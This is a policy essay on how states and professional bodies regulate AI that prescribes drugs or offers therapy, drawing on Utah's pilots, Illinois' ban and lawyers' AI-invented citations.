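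These figures are encouraging for routine requests but are weak evidence of safety. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and could see what the software had recommended, the same conditions under which Biro's physicians missed most of the errors. When a physician held back a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and counting either one's approval raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 per cent. But the company did not seek a second opinion when the first physician agreed, so the second review could only raise the rate. The agreement rate also does not measure whether patients stayed well.

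The sample is also small for detecting serious errors. The company could originally move to the second phase after 250 renewals. Even if none of those contained a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. Checking a tenth of later renewals would add little. If five serious errors occur among 1,000 renewals, a 10 per cent sample has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. If reviewers notice only a third of the errors they look at, the chance of finding one drops to about 16 per cent. Utah has since improved the first test. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase.

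After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The office acknowledges on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it lacks "robust evidence on benefits" because most of those measurements come in later phases. The case for the pilot is that people who run out of refills often stop taking their medicine. That is a good reason to test the system, and the state will need to count how many patients kept taking their drugs.

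The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately, arguing that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. This is probably a little idealised, since busy offices may renew prescriptions without a full reassessment, and the board gave no figures on how often doctors do one. Its complaint about procedure was stronger. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five people then overseeing the programme were all AI specialists and none was a doctor.

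The state did not suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill. It then formed a working group with the board, which now comments on proposals before approval. Utah also removed flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, from Doctronic's list. A physician reading the list would probably have noticed that it included butalbital even though the office said the programme would not handle "addictive substances".

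Later pilots go beyond renewals. Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions for mild acne, limited to creams and gels for adults. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), though the state's own FAQ requires two physicians. For the next 500, the software prescribes and a physician reviews each day's cases afterward. Acne cream is a sensible place to start because a wrong choice is usually visible and reversible. Legion Health's psychiatric pilot is riskier. Its software must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The pilot's safety therefore depends on the software noticing what a patient has not said outright, which chatbots did poorly in Sentio's simulated crises.

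Every prescription in these pilots still carries a licensed physician's name, including those that no physician saw before the pharmacist did. Utah has kept the part of the usual rule that assigns responsibility but, after the first phase, dropped most of the part that requires review. It is unclear how far the companies share that responsibility. The health law scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked it out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The state requires the companies to insure against the AI's errors or cover the cost themselves, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability in their terms of use.

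### Licensing the software

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given software a medical licence and should admit it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that he wants AI to meet common standards before it practises, as doctors do. Utah is considering something similar. Under one model in its briefing to the board, the FDA would evaluate the software's "training", then the state would supervise a "digital residency" and afterwards enforce the rules as it does for physicians.

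Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA cleared it. The most developed proposal is the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. It would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice that includes technologists as well as clinicians, and would license software by how independently it acts and how serious the condition is. It also includes a finding that regulators must not use the rules to protect the incomes of "human incumbents".

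A licence would let a board suspend a product, which present law does not allow. It would also let examiners test software far more thoroughly than they test people, with thousands of cases in an afternoon. But boards license a physician once and renew the licence with little re-examination because people change slowly, whereas a developer can replace a licensed system overnight under the same name. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, has told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now passes to doctors. That may be an improvement, but the tuned system would not be the one the physicians had reviewed. A software licence would therefore have to name a version and lapse when that version changed.

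In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello raised a related worry about "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor can extend what the system does with less scrutiny than the first version received. According to the state's briefing, there are about 40 further proposals for pilots, so the medical board may soon have more to read than its members have time for.

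Medical boards elsewhere have not yet agreed on a common position. A workgroup of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is to draft recommendations or model guidelines. Its charge, as reproduced by New York's education department (NYSED, 2026), includes AI "performing functions that may fall within the practice of medicine". The word "may" leaves open whether boards have jurisdiction. On 30 July, in a letter posted by Public Citizen (2026), eleven organisations asked the federation to push boards to oppose AI renewal systems until their legality and safety had been reviewed.

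Federal law could override all of this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Laws that reserve therapy to humans

Illinois took the opposite course in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 for each breach. NASW's Illinois chapter campaigned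 for the bill, citing cases in which chatbots had pushed people in crisis towards dangerous behaviour.

A ban is easy to justify while chatbots handle crises unreliably and no company can show what happens to its users. It also gives a regulator power over unlicensed businesses. But the law covers only services offered as therapy. The developer of Ash, a therapy app, therefore blocked users in Illinois, while people there can still talk about their depression to ChatGPT, which does not present itself as therapy. The law may have removed a product designed with mental health in mind while leaving a general-purpose chatbot available.

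The Act also lets professionals keep the uses of AI that save them time but forbids the use that competes with them. The social workers may still have been sincere, and clients have good reasons to want a human. But the legislature could have asked for a trial or exempted a supervised one, as Utah did for prescriptions. Because elected legislators passed the ban, it hardly raises the antitrust problem that the Texas Medical Board's telephone rule did.

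California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the AI's advice. They may offer a chatbot that discusses anxiety, but they may not call it a psychologist. Enforcing the rule requires no evidence about outcomes, because the suggestion is false whether or not the advice is good. The law also gives the health licensing boards jurisdiction over violations, so boards that could previously discipline only their licensees can now act against a software company, at least over how it describes its product.

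Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. Disclosure does little to protect someone who already knows the therapist is a machine, and who may prefer it for that reason.

### What invented citations show about enforcement

Law is a useful comparison because lawyers' errors with AI are unusually easy to find. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion resembles the health professions' guidance. It requires lawyers to understand a tool's limits, get informed consent before giving a client's confidential information to a system that learns from it, and verify the output to a degree that depends on the task. The ABA is more specific about fees than most health bodies. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, so the client pays less if AI speeds up the drafting.

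The best-known breach, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), came before the opinion. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world reported the story, yet by November 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases of invented material in court filings. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, disqualified three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not working.

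She may have been right, but the count alone can't prove it. Far more lawyers used AI in 2025 than in 2023, more people were looking for false citations, and many of the filings came from people representing themselves, whom no bar association can discipline.

The cases are better evidence about review. False citations got through even though a lawyer can check one in a minute, an opponent has every reason to check it, and the judge's staff may look it up too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations but refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's fees, partly because the other side hadn't noticed the quotations were invented. Two federal judges withdrew their own orders that summer and later explained that staff had used AI and the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

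No opposing party checks a clinical note. The client will probably never read it, and a board will see it only if something goes wrong. Professional bodies that copy the lawyers' rule of personal responsibility therefore shouldn't expect to catch even as large a share of errors as the legal profession does. They would need audits to do the checking that opposing counsel does in legal cases.

### Who should write the rules

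Utah's experience supports giving the professions a large role. The state needed licensed physicians to review the software, put their names on its prescriptions and judge whether its mistakes were dangerous. A medical board already has rules that those physicians must follow, and investigators who have read years of complaints about bad prescribing. A commerce department has to get that knowledge from others. Utah did not get enough of it, and a barbiturate ended up on the software's drug list.

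The objection is that boards have power over the wrong people. Oskowitz imagines AI doing the routine work so that doctors can manage thousands more patients than they can today. If a board revoked the licence of the physician whose name is on the prescriptions, the company could hire another and keep its software unchanged. Most agencies that have acted against developers are outside the professions. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its claims to be a "robot lawyer", after finding that the company had never tested whether its product performed like a human lawyer. California's law suggests that legislators have chosen to leave this gap, since they can extend a board's jurisdiction.

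Even a board with that power would have a financial interest in the answer, as the North Carolina dentists did, because software would replace visits and sessions that its members are paid for. The Cicero Institute proposes a separate board that includes technologists, but people who build such systems also have an interest in the answer, as does a state that wants to attract AI companies. A mixed board looks sensible if clinicians judge which errors are serious, people without a stake in either industry hold the deciding votes, and patients have more than one seat. Members would then at least have to persuade someone who doesn't share their incentives.

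Whoever writes the rules will need information that only developers have, and in most cases will also need a state that can compel developers to disclose it.

| What the rule-writer needs | What it would make possible | What Utah requires in its pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, with the number of users | Calculating how often harm occurs | Reports of severe events within 24 hours, and monthly safety summaries |
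| Notice of model changes | Retesting before old results mislead anyone | Not among the reporting duties in the office's FAQ |
| Test access | Running scripted cases on the system patients use | A demonstration version before approval, and outside auditors later |
| Follow-up of patients | Finding out whether people got better | Planned for later phases |
| Power to stop the system | Limiting the damage from a mistake | The state may end an agreement at any time; the medical board may not |

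Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state also asks a company for the list of cases it used to try to break a generative system before signing an agreement. No professional association has obtained this much access from the makers of general-purpose chatbots. Utah could ask for it because Doctronic and Nolla needed the state's permission to operate. OpenAI needs no such permission for ChatGPT to talk to someone about their depression, so an association that wants the same access has to persuade the company or a legislature.

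Notice of model changes is probably the easiest of these to add. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes so that it can review them before they happen. A state could require these descriptions for any system it allows to prescribe, and send each one to the professional bodies whose members have to check the output.
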